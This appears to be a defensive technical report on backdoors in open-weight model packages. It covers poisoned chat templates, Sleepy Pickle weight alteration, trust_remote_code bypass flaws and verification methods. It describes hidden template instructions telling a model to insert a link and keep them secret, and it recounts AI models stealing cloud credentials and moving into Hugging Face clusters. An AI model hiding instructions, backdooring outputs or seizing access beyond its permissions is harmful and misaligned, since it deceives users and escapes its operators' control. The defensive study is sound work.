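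The program has ten standard conversations. They include a single question, a conversation with several turns, one with a system prompt, two that involve tools and three with different reasoning settings. On conversations without the word "haiku", the two templates in the example produce exactly the same prompts, so the standard tests would find nothing wrong. But the engineer can add other conversations, and parsing has already shown which word to include:

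| Test conversation | Publisher's template | Template with the new lines |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the weather | The user's turn, then the marker for the assistant's turn | The same prompt |
| A request for a haiku about rain | The user's turn, then the marker for the assistant's turn | A system turn about a penguin, then the same text |

Unless the parser or the comparison has turned up a trigger, the engineer has to guess it, and no set of tests can include every phrase a user might type. Test rendering is better for finding out what a known difference does. If a redistributor has rearranged a whole template, the line-by-line comparison may list hundreds of changes, but the engineer can render the test prompts and see that most of the changes don't affect the result. The engineer can't dismiss a condition on message content this way unless one of the tests makes the condition true.

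For 100 popular templates, Jinja2 and llama.cpp gave the same prompts on all seven of the most common types of conversation. They differed on unusual ones, such as those with messages that store their content as a list of parts, so the engineer should still use the engine that the application will use.

### What the platforms check

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for known malware and for files that run code when software loads them. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. To test these scans, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF files with poisoned templates and report that none of the scanners raised a warning. The researchers later removed the files.

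The evidence in their paper is a screenshot of one repository that contained an altered Phi-4 model and had passed a scan. One example can't give a detection rate, but it is enough to show that scans can miss instructions in a template, which none of the scanners was designed to look for. A "safe" label on a GGUF file is therefore not evidence that its template is safe.

The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. Hugging Face asked for more information on 11 June, and the researchers explained the same day how the repository page could mislead users. Hugging Face replied on 13 June that this was a matter of how the page displays templates and not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future versions.

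LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, automatically loads the template in a GGUF file. Its developers heard about the attack on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading ones they trust. Fogel notes that LM Studio's search page doesn't show the templates, which makes it hard for users to review them. On Hugging Face, users can at least read the template in each file's header.

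Hugging Face had treated templates that run code as a more serious problem, and searched its public files for them within weeks of the llama-cpp-python disclosure. By its reasoning, a template that takes over a computer is a security flaw, but one that makes a model lie or send data to a stranger isn't. That distinction is hard to defend when the model controls a browser or a coding tool.

There is little sign that the platforms had changed their approach by late 2026. OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, lists a November conference talk by Fogel and Omer Hofman, two of the researchers behind the attack. Their abstract describes the template as the one component that none of Hugging Face's automated scanners checks. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, sells template checks, so it has an interest in publicising this gap.

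The talk also announces an open-source scanner that combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of public templates to recognise suspicious ones. The abstract gives no accuracy figures. The speakers have also proposed that CycloneDX, a standard for listing a program's components, treat the template as a separate component that a publisher can sign.

### Surveys of public files

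Three surveys have searched Hugging Face for malicious templates in GGUF files. The first, Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), looked only for templates that run code.

| | Hugging Face | Splunk | c4nary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | January 2026 | 2026 |
| Size | Over 116,000 models | 156,838 models | 192,032 repositories |
| Templates | In about 46,000 models | About 50 after grouping | 137,698 |
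| Method | Rendering in a sandbox and searching for suspicious text | Grouping, comparing and reading | Parsing, with eight rules |
| Suspicious | About 70 | None | 28 |
| Confirmed as running code | 1 | None reported | 24 |
| Confirmed as changing behaviour | Not tested | None reported | 4 |

The totals partly reflect the growth of the platform between 2024 and 2026. Templates also became more common, from about 40 per cent of models in Hugging Face's survey to 72 per cent of repositories in c4nary's. The surveys also counted differently, since *c4nary* counted a template again each time it appeared in another repository, while Splunk's 50 templates are those that remained after Hodgkinson removed duplicates.

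Even so, 50 is surprisingly low. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, only three months later. Hodgkinson removed "structural noise" as well as exact duplicates, but didn't explain what this included. If he merged nearly identical templates, he could have grouped one containing a backdoor of a few lines with harmless ones. His list of about 219,000 files was also much shorter than the 1.8 million that Fogel and colleagues counted, which suggests that it was incomplete or he counted files differently.

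Hodgkinson also compared the templates inside GGUF files with those that the repositories displayed. The differences were in style or structure, usually because someone had adapted the template for another program. He concluded that template poisoning was "plausible but currently unexploited". He found none of the code-running templates that c4nary reports. Some may be newer than his survey, and the grouping may have hidden others.

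Hugging Face's survey could have found a hidden instruction only by luck, because a template containing one renders normally in a sandbox and Hugging Face searched for text that suggested an attempt to run code. The one dangerous template it found was the demonstration by the researcher who had reported the llama-cpp-python flaw. The other 70 or so suspicious templates were harmless.

According to *c4nary*, the 24 code-running templates found later appear from their names and contents to be demonstrations, tests or research, which are to be expected after a well-publicised flaw. The increase from one to 24 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attacks had become more common. *Canary*, an earlier page about the project, reported 20 code-running templates among about 185,000 models and four that change behaviour, and called both groups malicious. *c4nary* also reports four that change behaviour,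 but describes them as test or research files. This is a significant correction for estimates of how often real attacks occur.

The clearest of the four is in the repository `n0ni/test-qwen2.5-7B`. Its template adds a link to the conversation, with instructions for the model to make the link look helpful and keep the instructions secret. Working behavioural backdoors have therefore been publicly available on the platform, even if this one was only a test.

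The program made 140 "fail" findings in the 28 repositories, and its developer claims that none of them was a false positive. The project's account includes no confirmation of this from an outside reviewer. The developer had also corrected the rules whenever they flagged harmless templates on Hugging Face, so a low number of false alarms there is partly a result of that tuning. The claim covers only the "fail" findings. If the 0.29 per cent rate of warnings applied to all 137,698 templates, there would be about 400 warnings to review as well. The claim also doesn't cover malicious templates that the program missed. The developer could estimate how many there were by adding known backdoors to the collection and counting how many the program found.

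None of the surveys found a template that secretly changed a model's answers and seemed intended for real victims. This is useful evidence that such attacks were not widespread in the files they examined, but weaker evidence about the platform as a whole, because c4nary read only one representative file from each repository. The 180,000 repositories held 1.8 million GGUF files, so about nine in ten went unread. Those could include poisoned files that an attacker placed after a clean one.

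Surveying every file is feasible. At 20 megabytes each, the headers of 1.8 million files would total about 36 terabytes, and Hugging Face already has them on its own servers.

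## Custom model code and configuration files

Some models come with Python code that runs without the sandbox a well-maintained inference engine applies to chat templates. Once the loading library imports it, the code can read files, open network connections and alter the model, with all the permissions of the person who loaded the model. A configuration file can also change a model's answers through settings that contain no code.

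### How a configuration file leads to running code

Hugging Face's Transformers library implements many architectures, and the `model_type` entry in `config.json` selects one. A publisher with a new architecture can put the code for it in the repository instead. An `auto_map` entry then links each of the library's general loading classes to a class in one of the repository's Python files.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The file `configuration_deepseek.py` in the model's repository defines the class `DeepseekV3Config`. The `auto_map` entry for this class reads `configuration_deepseek.DeepseekV3Config`, and a similar entry names the class that defines the model. An entry can also point to a different repository, in which case the library fetches the code from there.

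When the engineer calls `from_pretrained`, the function that loads a model, the library downloads `config.json` and reads `auto_map`. If it has permission to use the custom class, it downloads the Python files, copies them to a local cache and imports them. Importing a Python file runs every statement at its top level, so an attacker's code can run before the model exists. The library then creates a model object from the class and loads the weights into it. From then on, the class's `forward` method does the computation for each new token.

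The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the library may run a model's custom code, and it is off by default. With the setting off, the library uses its own implementation of the architecture if it has one. If the architecture exists only as custom code, the library prompts the user for permission or stops with an error. The setting doesn't restrict what the code does once it runs.

Other software has copied the arrangement. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, uses the same setting with a different file, `model_index.json`. A field in that file can name a custom class, according to GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026). The inference engine vLLM also has a `trust_remote_code` option.

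### Two kinds of harm

Malicious model code can take over the computer that loads it, or it can leave the computer alone and change what the model does.

| | Taking over the computer | Changing the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Usually while the library imports the file | Whenever the model runs, or only on a trigger |
| What it needs | Files, credentials or a network connection | The model's inputs and outputs |
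| What an engineer might notice | New processes, files or connections | Wrong answers, if a test sets them off |
| Effect of isolating the program | Limits the damage | Little or none |

A few extra lines in a model's `forward` method can have the same effect as a backdoor in its computation graph. They are also easier to write, because Python code can read the date, the computer's name or a web page as well as the token IDs.

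The code can also change the weights after the library has read them. The model in memory then has different weights from the reference copy, even though every tensor on disk matches it.

### Sleepy Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many PyTorch models still use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object, and an attacker can add instructions that run any code. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, published in 2024 by the security company Trail of Bits, was an early demonstration of this.

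Attackers had already used pickle files to break into computers, but such attacks often fail because attackers can't know in advance what firewall or permissions will restrict their code. Trail of Bits' technique, Sleepy Pickle, instead targets the model, which is in the same file. It alters the model in memory as the file loads, either by changing some of the weights or by replacing the methods that process inputs and outputs.

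In the first of the company's three examples, researchers used a technique for editing single facts to compute a small change to the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model. The change made the model output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, but left its other knowledge intact. The instructions added to the file increased its size by less than 0.1 per cent. These instructions first checked the computer's time zone, so an attacker could limit the attack to one region.

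The second example recorded the text that users gave the model and returned it to anyone whose input contained a secret word. The stolen data left through the model's ordinary answers, so a firewall wouldn't have blocked it. The third added malicious links to summaries of web pages. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for any of the examples.

According to Trail of Bits, the attack leaves no trace on disk, and a static comparison can't detect the changes to the model. That is true of the altered model, which exists only in memory, but the pickle file with the extra instructions is still on disk, and its digest differs from the publisher's. An engineer who compares digests would catch a redistributor who had added the instructions, but comparing only the extracted tensors would show a complete match.

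Trail of Bits points out that instructions in any pickle file can corrupt a model if the same program loads both files. A safetensors model with the correct digest is therefore still at risk if the program also opens an untrusted pickle file, such as a saved dataset.

Comparing the tensors in memory after loading would reveal changed weights but not replaced methods. Malicious code in the same program could also interfere with the comparison. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding pickle altogether and considers pickle scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against a determined attacker.

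### How many models need custom code

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms, then ran several code analysers on them, including Bandit and Semgrep, which look for insecure programming patterns.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Of these, flagged by Bandit | Of these, flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
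| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |

The researchers counted a repository if it had the label `custom_code` or contained files with names typical of custom code, such as those beginning with `modeling_`. Some of these models may load without their custom code, so the share that needs it could be lower. OpenCSG also mirrors repositories from other platforms, so the study may have counted some models twice. Even so, an engineer can load the great majority of models on the three large platforms with `trust_remote_code` off.

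The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. Siddiq and colleagues traced which ones the loading process could reach and kept 67,009 for the analysis.

Most of the findings are minor. On Hugging Face, 78 per cent of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions. More than 95 per cent of the alerts from a third analyser, CodeQL, concerned code that might reveal a secret through how long a comparison takes. Many of these may be false alarms, because language-model code routinely compares "tokens", a word that in security software often means a password or key.

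Semgrep's findings are more serious. About two thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involve unsafe loading of saved data, mostly through pickle. It also found 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as code. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses, though most probably come from careless programming.

The researchers also searched for known malware patterns with a tool called YARA. On Hugging Face, 82.5 per cent of the matches were to a file format for 3D models, and most of the other common matches were signs of code that detects virtual machines. The researchers write in the results section that these matches don't confirm malicious behaviour, but in the conclusion they call them malicious code. The evidence supports the results section, so the study didn't confirm any attack. It also provides little evidence about code that alters a model's answers, because these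 tools look for threats to the computer and not for a changed `forward` method.

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions of the trust settings. Some developers thought that turning on `trust_remote_code` only let the library read metadata. Others thought that choosing a fixed version of a model also granted trust, or that the setting worked the same way for every architecture. Some copied repositories and edited the files to avoid turning the setting on. These discussions came mainly from people having trouble with the setting, so they show which mistakes occur but not how common those mistakes are.

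As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning. None of them isolated custom code while a model loaded.

### A configuration entry that ran code

Users expect no code from a repository to run when `trust_remote_code` is off. Several flaws disclosed in 2026 broke this expectation. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the most widely reported one, CVE-2026-4372, which needed only one extra line in `config.json`.

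Transformers copied almost every entry in the file to an attribute of a configuration object, including attributes meant for internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the routine that computes attention. The library could also download such routines, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the attribute's value had the form `owner/repository`, the library downloaded that repository and imported its Python code.

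The permission check covered `auto_map` but not kernels, so an attacker could publish a model repository with no Python files and keep the malicious code in a second repository. Transformers already removed the internal entry when saving a configuration, but not when reading one.

Version 5.3.0 of Transformers, from March 2026, fixed the flaw by ignoring two internal attributes when it reads a configuration and by requiring `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted entries, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against names the developers have thought of.

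The sources disagree about which versions are vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security says the attack works only from version 4.56.0 onwards, and only if the optional `kernels` package is installed. Engineers can avoid the flaw by upgrading to 5.3.0 or later.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The second number is a better guide to exposure. Neither is a count of people, since automated systems download the same package many times. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no known exploitation as of 26 May 2026, according to MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026). The flaw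 had become public two days earlier, 81 days after the fix.

Attackers do publish malicious repositories, however. Pluto Security cites one that HiddenLayer reported in 2026, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords and keys, but victims had to run a script themselves, a step that CVE-2026-4372 would have removed.

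### Checks in the wrong place

In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) trace a group of related flaws in Diffusers to one design error. The function that downloads a repository checked for custom code, but a different function later decided which code to load. Any code that the first function missed and the second found would run without permission.

In CVE-2026-44827, if the user hadn't named a custom file, the loading function turned Python's empty value, `None`, into text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The download function didn't treat that file as custom code. An attacker's `None.py` could also return a working image generator, so the user would see nothing unusual.

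CVE-2026-45804 arose because the library downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code after the check. Zaban and Shani put this gap at about 0.3 seconds. If a repository has 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, each change would catch about 0.035 downloads on average. The attacker would therefore have to make the change about 29 times to expect one victim, which is feasible with an automated script.

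OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three more ways around the check, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and a custom pipeline, the code that coordinates the model's parts, from another. The library looked for the pipeline's code in the first repository's file list and didn't find it, so the check passed. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder. The library had nothing to download, so it never ran the check. This affected users who downloaded a package and inspected it before loading it.

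According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), two vLLM files that implement the Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5 models always passed `trust_remote_code=True` when loading certain components, regardless of the user's setting. Developers had fixed two similar flaws elsewhere in vLLM, but those fixes didn't cover these files. Rapid7 reports that a second record of the same problem, CVE-2026-4944, lists only version 0.14.1. A vulnerability scanner that relied on this record alone would miss the other affected versions.

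CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw, in a feature that lets a repository supply its own code for generating text. Transformers copied this code to the local cache before asking for permission. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the disk. CERT/CC warns that a later load might run it if the cache is reused. Because that would take a further step, the flaw doesn't by itself give an attacker control.

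| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | All before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 (VU#456290) | Transformers | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | No patch as of 1 September 2026 |

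The Diffusers versions also appear in Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* and OSV's *CVE-2026-45804*, and the vLLM versions in MITRE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026). Upgrading Transformers to 5.3.0 fixes the first flaw but not the last.

All of these flaws come from checking the user's permission separately from loading the code. If a program checks permission in one function but another function can fetch or import code without that check, the user's refusal has no effect. Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check into the function that handles every custom Python file, whether from a local folder or from Hugging Face, so any new loading feature that uses this function gets the check automatically.

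An engineer can test for this kind of error without knowing of a specific flaw. The engineer makes a harmless package whose custom code only writes a marker file, then loads it in every way the application loads models, each time refusing permission to run custom code. If the marker file appears, the code ran despite the refusal. The test covers only the routes the engineer thinks of, and a package built around `auto_map` wouldn't have revealed the kernel flaw.

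### Settings that change answers without code

Turning off custom code doesn't make a configuration file harmless. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(s(i)/t) / Σ e^(s(j)/t)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, t is the temperature setting, and the sum covers every token j in the vocabulary. In a safetensors repository, `generation_config.json` can set the temperature, forbid certain tokens or add a number to a token's score.

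Suppose a model is deciding whether to grant a request, and only three tokens have any real chance of being chosen. Their scores are 4 for "deny", 2.5 for "allow" and 1 for "review".

| Setting | "deny" | "allow" | "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Temperature 2 | 59.0% | 27.9% | 13.2% |
| Temperature 1, "deny" forbidden | 0% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Temperature 1, 3 added to the score of "allow" | 18.1% | 81.0% | 0.9% |

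The weights, computation graph, tokenizer and prompt are the same in every row. Temperature doesn't affect an application that always picks the most likely token, but the settings in the last two rows would still change its answer from "deny" to "allow".

These settings usually apply to every prompt, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of exposing tampering. Some are more selective, such as `sequence_bias`, which can raise or lower a token's score only when that token would complete a chosen sequence. An attacker could use this to favour one company's name after the words "I would recommend", and the model would otherwise answer normally.

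The `eos_token_id` entry can list several end-of-sequence tokens, also called stop tokens. If someone adds the ID for "However", the answer ends where a warning or qualification might have started. Removing the real stop token may cause the model to continue into the user's next message until it reaches the length limit. Lowering the length limit can also cut off the end of an answer.

Other numbers in the configuration change the model's computation. Some models with long context windows, including versions of Phi-3, have two lists of factors for encoding token positions, one for short prompts and one for long ones. Changing only the second list would affect long prompts but not short ones, so prompt length would act as the trigger. This is inferred from how the library uses the two lists, not from an experiment. Badly chosen factors are more likely to make the output incoherent than to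 produce a particular false answer.

To check the settings, the engineer compares every entry in `config.json` and `generation_config.json` with the publisher's files and decodes any token IDs with a trusted tokenizer. Differences can be legitimate, because quantization adds entries and redistributors sometimes correct a stop token, so the engineer looks for the reason behind each one. Pluto Security advises rejecting files that contain unexpected names starting with an underscore. Ordinary files also contain some names of this kind, such as `_class_name` in Diffusers.

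Inference engines differ in which of these settings they use, and an application can override them. It is safer for the application to set the temperature, stop tokens and length limit itself, and for the engineer to print the settings in force while the model runs, since any setting the application doesn't override may still come from the package.

### Pinning a revision

If the package needs custom code, the engineer should first choose one exact version. On Hugging Face, each version has a commit hash, a long string that identifies the state of all the repository's files. The engineer passes this hash to the library as `revision`. A branch name such as `main` isn't enough, because the publisher can change which version it refers to.

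Pinning would have prevented the timing attack on Diffusers, because both requests would have fetched the same version. Zaban and Shani found a similar problem in Transformers that occurs after the user has agreed to run custom code. In some cases, the library reads the configuration from one version and fetches the code from a newer one. It prints a warning that recommends pinning but still runs the code. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw. If `auto_map` points to a second repository, the engineer has to pin that one separately with `code_revision`.

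A pinned version can still be malicious, and it can download other files that aren't pinned. Bandit flagged 3,803 unsafe Hugging Face downloads in the custom code that Siddiq and colleagues examined on that platform. In CVE-2026-4372, pinning the model wouldn't have pinned the kernel, because the kernel was in another repository.

### Reading the code that will run

The engineer starts with the files that `auto_map` names and follows their imports. Comparing these files with the publisher's copy shows what a redistributor has changed. If there is no publisher's copy, the engineer reads everything and looks for code that opens network connections, starts new processes, accesses files outside the package, decodes text and runs it, or changes the weights after loading. Any condition in `forward` that depends on particular token IDs also needs an explanation.

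It's also worth listing every Python file in the repository, including those that seem unused. That would have exposed `None.py`, which no configuration entry mentioned.

Reading the code does not reliably reveal a well-hidden backdoor, as the trial by Briglia and colleagues showed. A Python program can also assemble code while it runs, so the harmful part may not be in any file. The packages that the model's code imports run with the same permissions, and few engineers will read them.

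### Using the library's own implementation

The engineer can often avoid custom code. A new architecture may first appear as custom code and later be added to Transformers, while the repository keeps its old Python files. With `trust_remote_code` on, the library can run those files even if it has its own implementation, so the engineer should leave the setting off and see whether the model loads.

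This removes any backdoor in the repository's `forward` method and means the engineer depends on code that many more people have read. The two implementations may not behave identically, so the engineer should compare their outputs on the same prompts, running the repository's version in isolation.

The library's implementation still uses the package's weights, tokenizer, template and settings. It also doesn't protect against flaws in the library, as CVE-2026-4372 showed, so the library needs updates even if the model stays at one version.

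### Loading in isolation

Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container with no credentials, no outgoing network connections and as little access to files as possible. An engineer can download the pinned files on another machine and copy them to the isolated one. Loading the local copy with Diffusers requires version 0.38.0 or later, since earlier versions skipped the check for local folders. A new container with an empty cache also avoids the leftover files that CERT/CC describes.

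A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why credentials matter. Zaban and Shani recount that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker, which OpenAI later identified as its own models, then collected cloud credentials and used its access to move into several internal clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models.

Code that seems harmless in an isolated test may still act maliciously in production. Trail of Bits' first example checked the time zone before it acted, and other code could check whether it was running in a container. The application therefore needs the same isolation when it serves real users. Even then, the model must receive users' text and send back answers, and the data-stealing version of Sleepy Pickle needed only that access.

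If the weights exist only as a pickle file, the engineer can load them in an isolated environment, save the tensors as safetensors, and then use only the new file with the library's own implementation. This removes the pickle instructions and any changes they made to methods. But if the instructions changed the weights during loading, the new file contains the changed weights.

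## Testing the weights inside a trusted architecture, tokenizer and template

An engineer who distrusts a repackaged model can keep only its weight tensors and load them into the original publisher's architecture, tokenizer, chat template and settings. This discards any tampering outside the weights, so the engineer doesn't have to inspect the other files to find it.

The engineer with the eight-billion-parameter chat model already knows that its tensors match the publisher's exactly, so the engineer could deploy the publisher's whole package. Rebuilding is more useful when the redistributor's weights differ for a legitimate reason, such as compression or fine-tuning, or when the publisher has withdrawn the original weights.

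| Change to the package | After the rebuild |
|---|---|
| Operations or branches added to the computation graph | Gone |
| Trigger pattern, steering vector or small network in extra tensors | Gone, because the publisher's graph never reads them |
| Edited vocabulary, merge rules or normalizer | Gone |
| Hidden instruction in the chat template | Gone |
| Custom model code or altered settings | Gone |
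| Extra row in the embedding matrix | The matrix has the wrong shape, so loading should fail |
| Altered row in a reserved slot | Still there |
| Backdoor trained into the weights | Still there |

### Moving the tensors

For a GGUF file, the engineer converts the publisher's safetensors repository with llama.cpp, keeps the new file's metadata and replaces its tensors with the redistributor's. The metadata has to come from the publisher because it includes the tokenizer, the template and some of the numbers used in the computation. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that can do part of this. They wrote it to make poisoned files, but it replaces the template without changing any tensor data, so it can also restore the publisher's template.

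Every tensor's name and shape must match what the publisher's architecture expects. Missing tensors matter as much as extra ones, because some loaders replace them with random numbers and only print a warning. PyTorch's basic loading function stops with an error if a name is missing or unexpected, unless the user turns this check off.

For GGUF files, *c4nary* can list the structural differences between two models. It also checks that the tensors agree with the metadata, for example that the file has the declared number of layers and that the vocabulary fits the embedding matrix. It never reads the tensor values, and its developer warns that a model with a backdoor in its weights has the same structure as a clean one.

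An extra tensor needs an explanation even though the rebuilt model won't use it. It may hold scaling factors, which some compression formats add. But if it is a single list of numbers as long as a hidden state, it may be a steering vector, which would be a good reason to reject the redistributor's other files too.

The software that runs the model has to come from that software's developers, not from the redistributor. Reading the suspect file is also risky. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader could make the program read or write memory outside the space reserved for the file. The developers have fixed it, but the engineer should still extract the tensors with an up-to-date reader on an isolated machine. *Proof of Concept*, a repository on Hugging Face, demonstrates that two programs can interpret the same GGUF file differently, so the engineer should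 check the rebuilt file with the program that will run it.

### Repeating the conversion of a compressed file

Suppose the redistributor also offers the chat model as a four-bit GGUF file. Its tensors differ from the publisher's because compression rounds them. The engineer can compress the publisher's weights in the same way and compare the results. If every tensor matches exactly, compression alone accounts for the difference from the publisher's weights, and the engineer doesn't have to allow for any rounding error.

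llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the project's compression program, describes the steps. The engineer downloads the publisher's files, converts them to a 16-bit GGUF file with a script, and compresses that file with `llama-quantize`. In the popular Q4_K_M format, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 32.1 gigabytes at full size.

The engineer has to start from the publisher's files, not from a 16-bit GGUF file that the redistributor made, because the code in llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp* copies the input file's metadata and changes only a few entries. An edited template or vocabulary would therefore be copied into the new file.

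The engineer can compare the results with *llama-gguf-hash*, another program from the llama.cpp project. An ordinary digest of a GGUF file changes if someone edits the model's description, but *llama-gguf-hash* computes digests of the tensor data alone, one for each tensor and one for all of them together. If the overall digests differ, the individual ones identify the tensors that differ. The default hash favours speed, so the engineer should choose SHA-256 for a security check. The digests don't cover shapes and number types, so the engineer must compare those separately.

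### What prevents an exact match

The label Q4_K_M doesn't fully determine how the weights are quantized. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the GGUF specification, leaves the mixture of number types to whoever writes the conversion software. llama.cpp uses a four-bit type for most matrices, but a six-bit type for two matrices in certain layers. In an ordinary 32-layer model, these are the first four layers, the last four and every third layer in between, 16 in total. A version of llama.cpp with a different rule would produce different tensors from the same weights.

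| Cause of a mismatch | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|
| Different version of the program | Use the version the redistributor names, or try those from around the upload date |
| Importance matrix | Obtain the same matrix file |
| Types chosen by hand, or layers removed | Read the types and layers from the file and set the same options |
| Different precision before compression | Try both 16-bit and 32-bit starting files |
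| Compression of an already compressed file | Obtain the intermediate file |
| Different processor or compiler | Repeat the conversion with a similar machine and build |

The importance matrix is often the hardest of these to reproduce. llama.cpp computes it by running the model on a chosen text, and `llama-quantize` uses it to decide which weights to round most carefully. A GGUF file can include the name of the matrix file (the key appears in Debian's *quantize.cpp*), but the name alone isn't enough to recompute the matrix.

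The version can also be hard to identify because the program writes a format version into the file but not its own build number. Many people use GGUF-my-repo, an online converter that updates itself from llama.cpp's main branch every six hours. If the redistributor used it, the upload time narrows the search to a few builds.

Debian's *llama-quantize* has a `--dry-run` option that shows, without compressing anything, which type each tensor would get. The engineer can use it to match the redistributor's types before starting the full conversion.

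Repeating a `llama-quantize` conversion with the same version, importance matrix and options should be able to produce identical bytes, although the tool's guide doesn't guarantee it. The code draws no random numbers, and it compresses each row of a weight matrix separately, so the number of processor threads shouldn't affect the result. The closest thing to a guarantee is a source code comment about one rule for two older formats. The rule applies only with an importance matrix, so that users without one still get the "same quantization as before".

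That conclusion comes from reading the code, not from a published test. The engineer should first try to reproduce a compressed file from a source they trust. Qwen, for example, documents how to compress its models with llama.cpp and has released its own compressed versions.

If the match fails, the pattern of differences can help explain why. When nearly every compressed tensor differs, the engineer probably has the wrong version or matrix. When only a few tensors in one layer differ and their types are the same, a wrong setting is probably not the cause. The program never compresses some tensors, including those of the normalization layers, so these should match regardless of the options the redistributor chose. But they contain only a tiny share of the model's numbers.

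A check that accepts small differences is much weaker than one that requires an exact match. In a simple form of compression, the program divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. If a weight is 0.24 and the scale is 0.1, the program stores 2, which stands for 0.2. With a scale of 0.09, it stores 3, which stands for 0.27. Both results are legitimate, so the engineer would have to accept either. A malicious redistributor could choose between such values for billions of weights, and each choice would look like ordinary rounding.

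By this point the engineer has a compressed file made from the publisher's own weights. The safest course is to deploy that file, even if they never work out why the redistributor's file differs.

### Finding the altered part by substitution

Suppose a tester asks the repackaged chat model when Nikola Tesla moved to the United States and adds "please answer precisely". The model answers 1881, while the publisher's package gives the correct year, 1884. Both use the same weights, so something other than the weights must cause the error.

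The engineer compares the two packages at each point where one part hands its result to the next:

| Part | Input to both packages | What the engineer compares | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The tester's messages | Prompts, byte for byte | The redistributor's prompt has an extra instruction |
| Tokenizer, encoding | The publisher's prompt | Token IDs | Same |
| Computation graph | The publisher's token IDs | Raw scores for the next token | Same |
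| Sampler settings | The publisher's scores | Chosen token | Same |
| Tokenizer, decoding | The publisher's output IDs | Text | Same |

Both packages get the publisher's version of the input at every step. Otherwise, an altered prompt would change all the later results and could hide a second fault. Errors can also cancel out. For example, if two token IDs are swapped, a tokenizer that encodes and then decodes a text still returns the original.

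The engineer then swaps the suspected part between the two packages. If the publisher's package outputs 1881 with the redistributor's template, and the redistributor's package outputs 1884 with the publisher's template, the template is the cause. Fogel and colleagues did the same on a larger scale, comparing the original and edited templates on 18 models.

Swapping one part at a time can miss an attack that needs two altered parts, such as a template that inserts a rare token and a graph that reacts to it. Putting only one of them into the publisher's package would not change the answer. The engineer can instead try all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of template, tokenizer, graph and settings. Comparing the prompts would also reveal the inserted token.

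Text and token IDs should match exactly, but raw scores may not, because computers round the results of arithmetic and may add the same numbers in a different order. In *reproducible ai*, a company's account of running models on several machines, fixing the random seeds and turning off non-deterministic operations didn't remove the differences between machines with different hardware. The engineer should therefore run both graphs on one machine, with the same batch size, and measure the largest difference between their scores:

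D = max |s(i) − s′(i)|

Here s(i) and s′(i) are the scores that the two graphs give to token i. Ordinary prompts show how large D is when nothing is wrong. If D stays below 0.001 on a hundred ordinary prompts and reaches 6 on the suspicious one, rounding isn't the cause of the larger value. Comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing answers, since a backdoor may raise a token's score without making that token the most likely choice.

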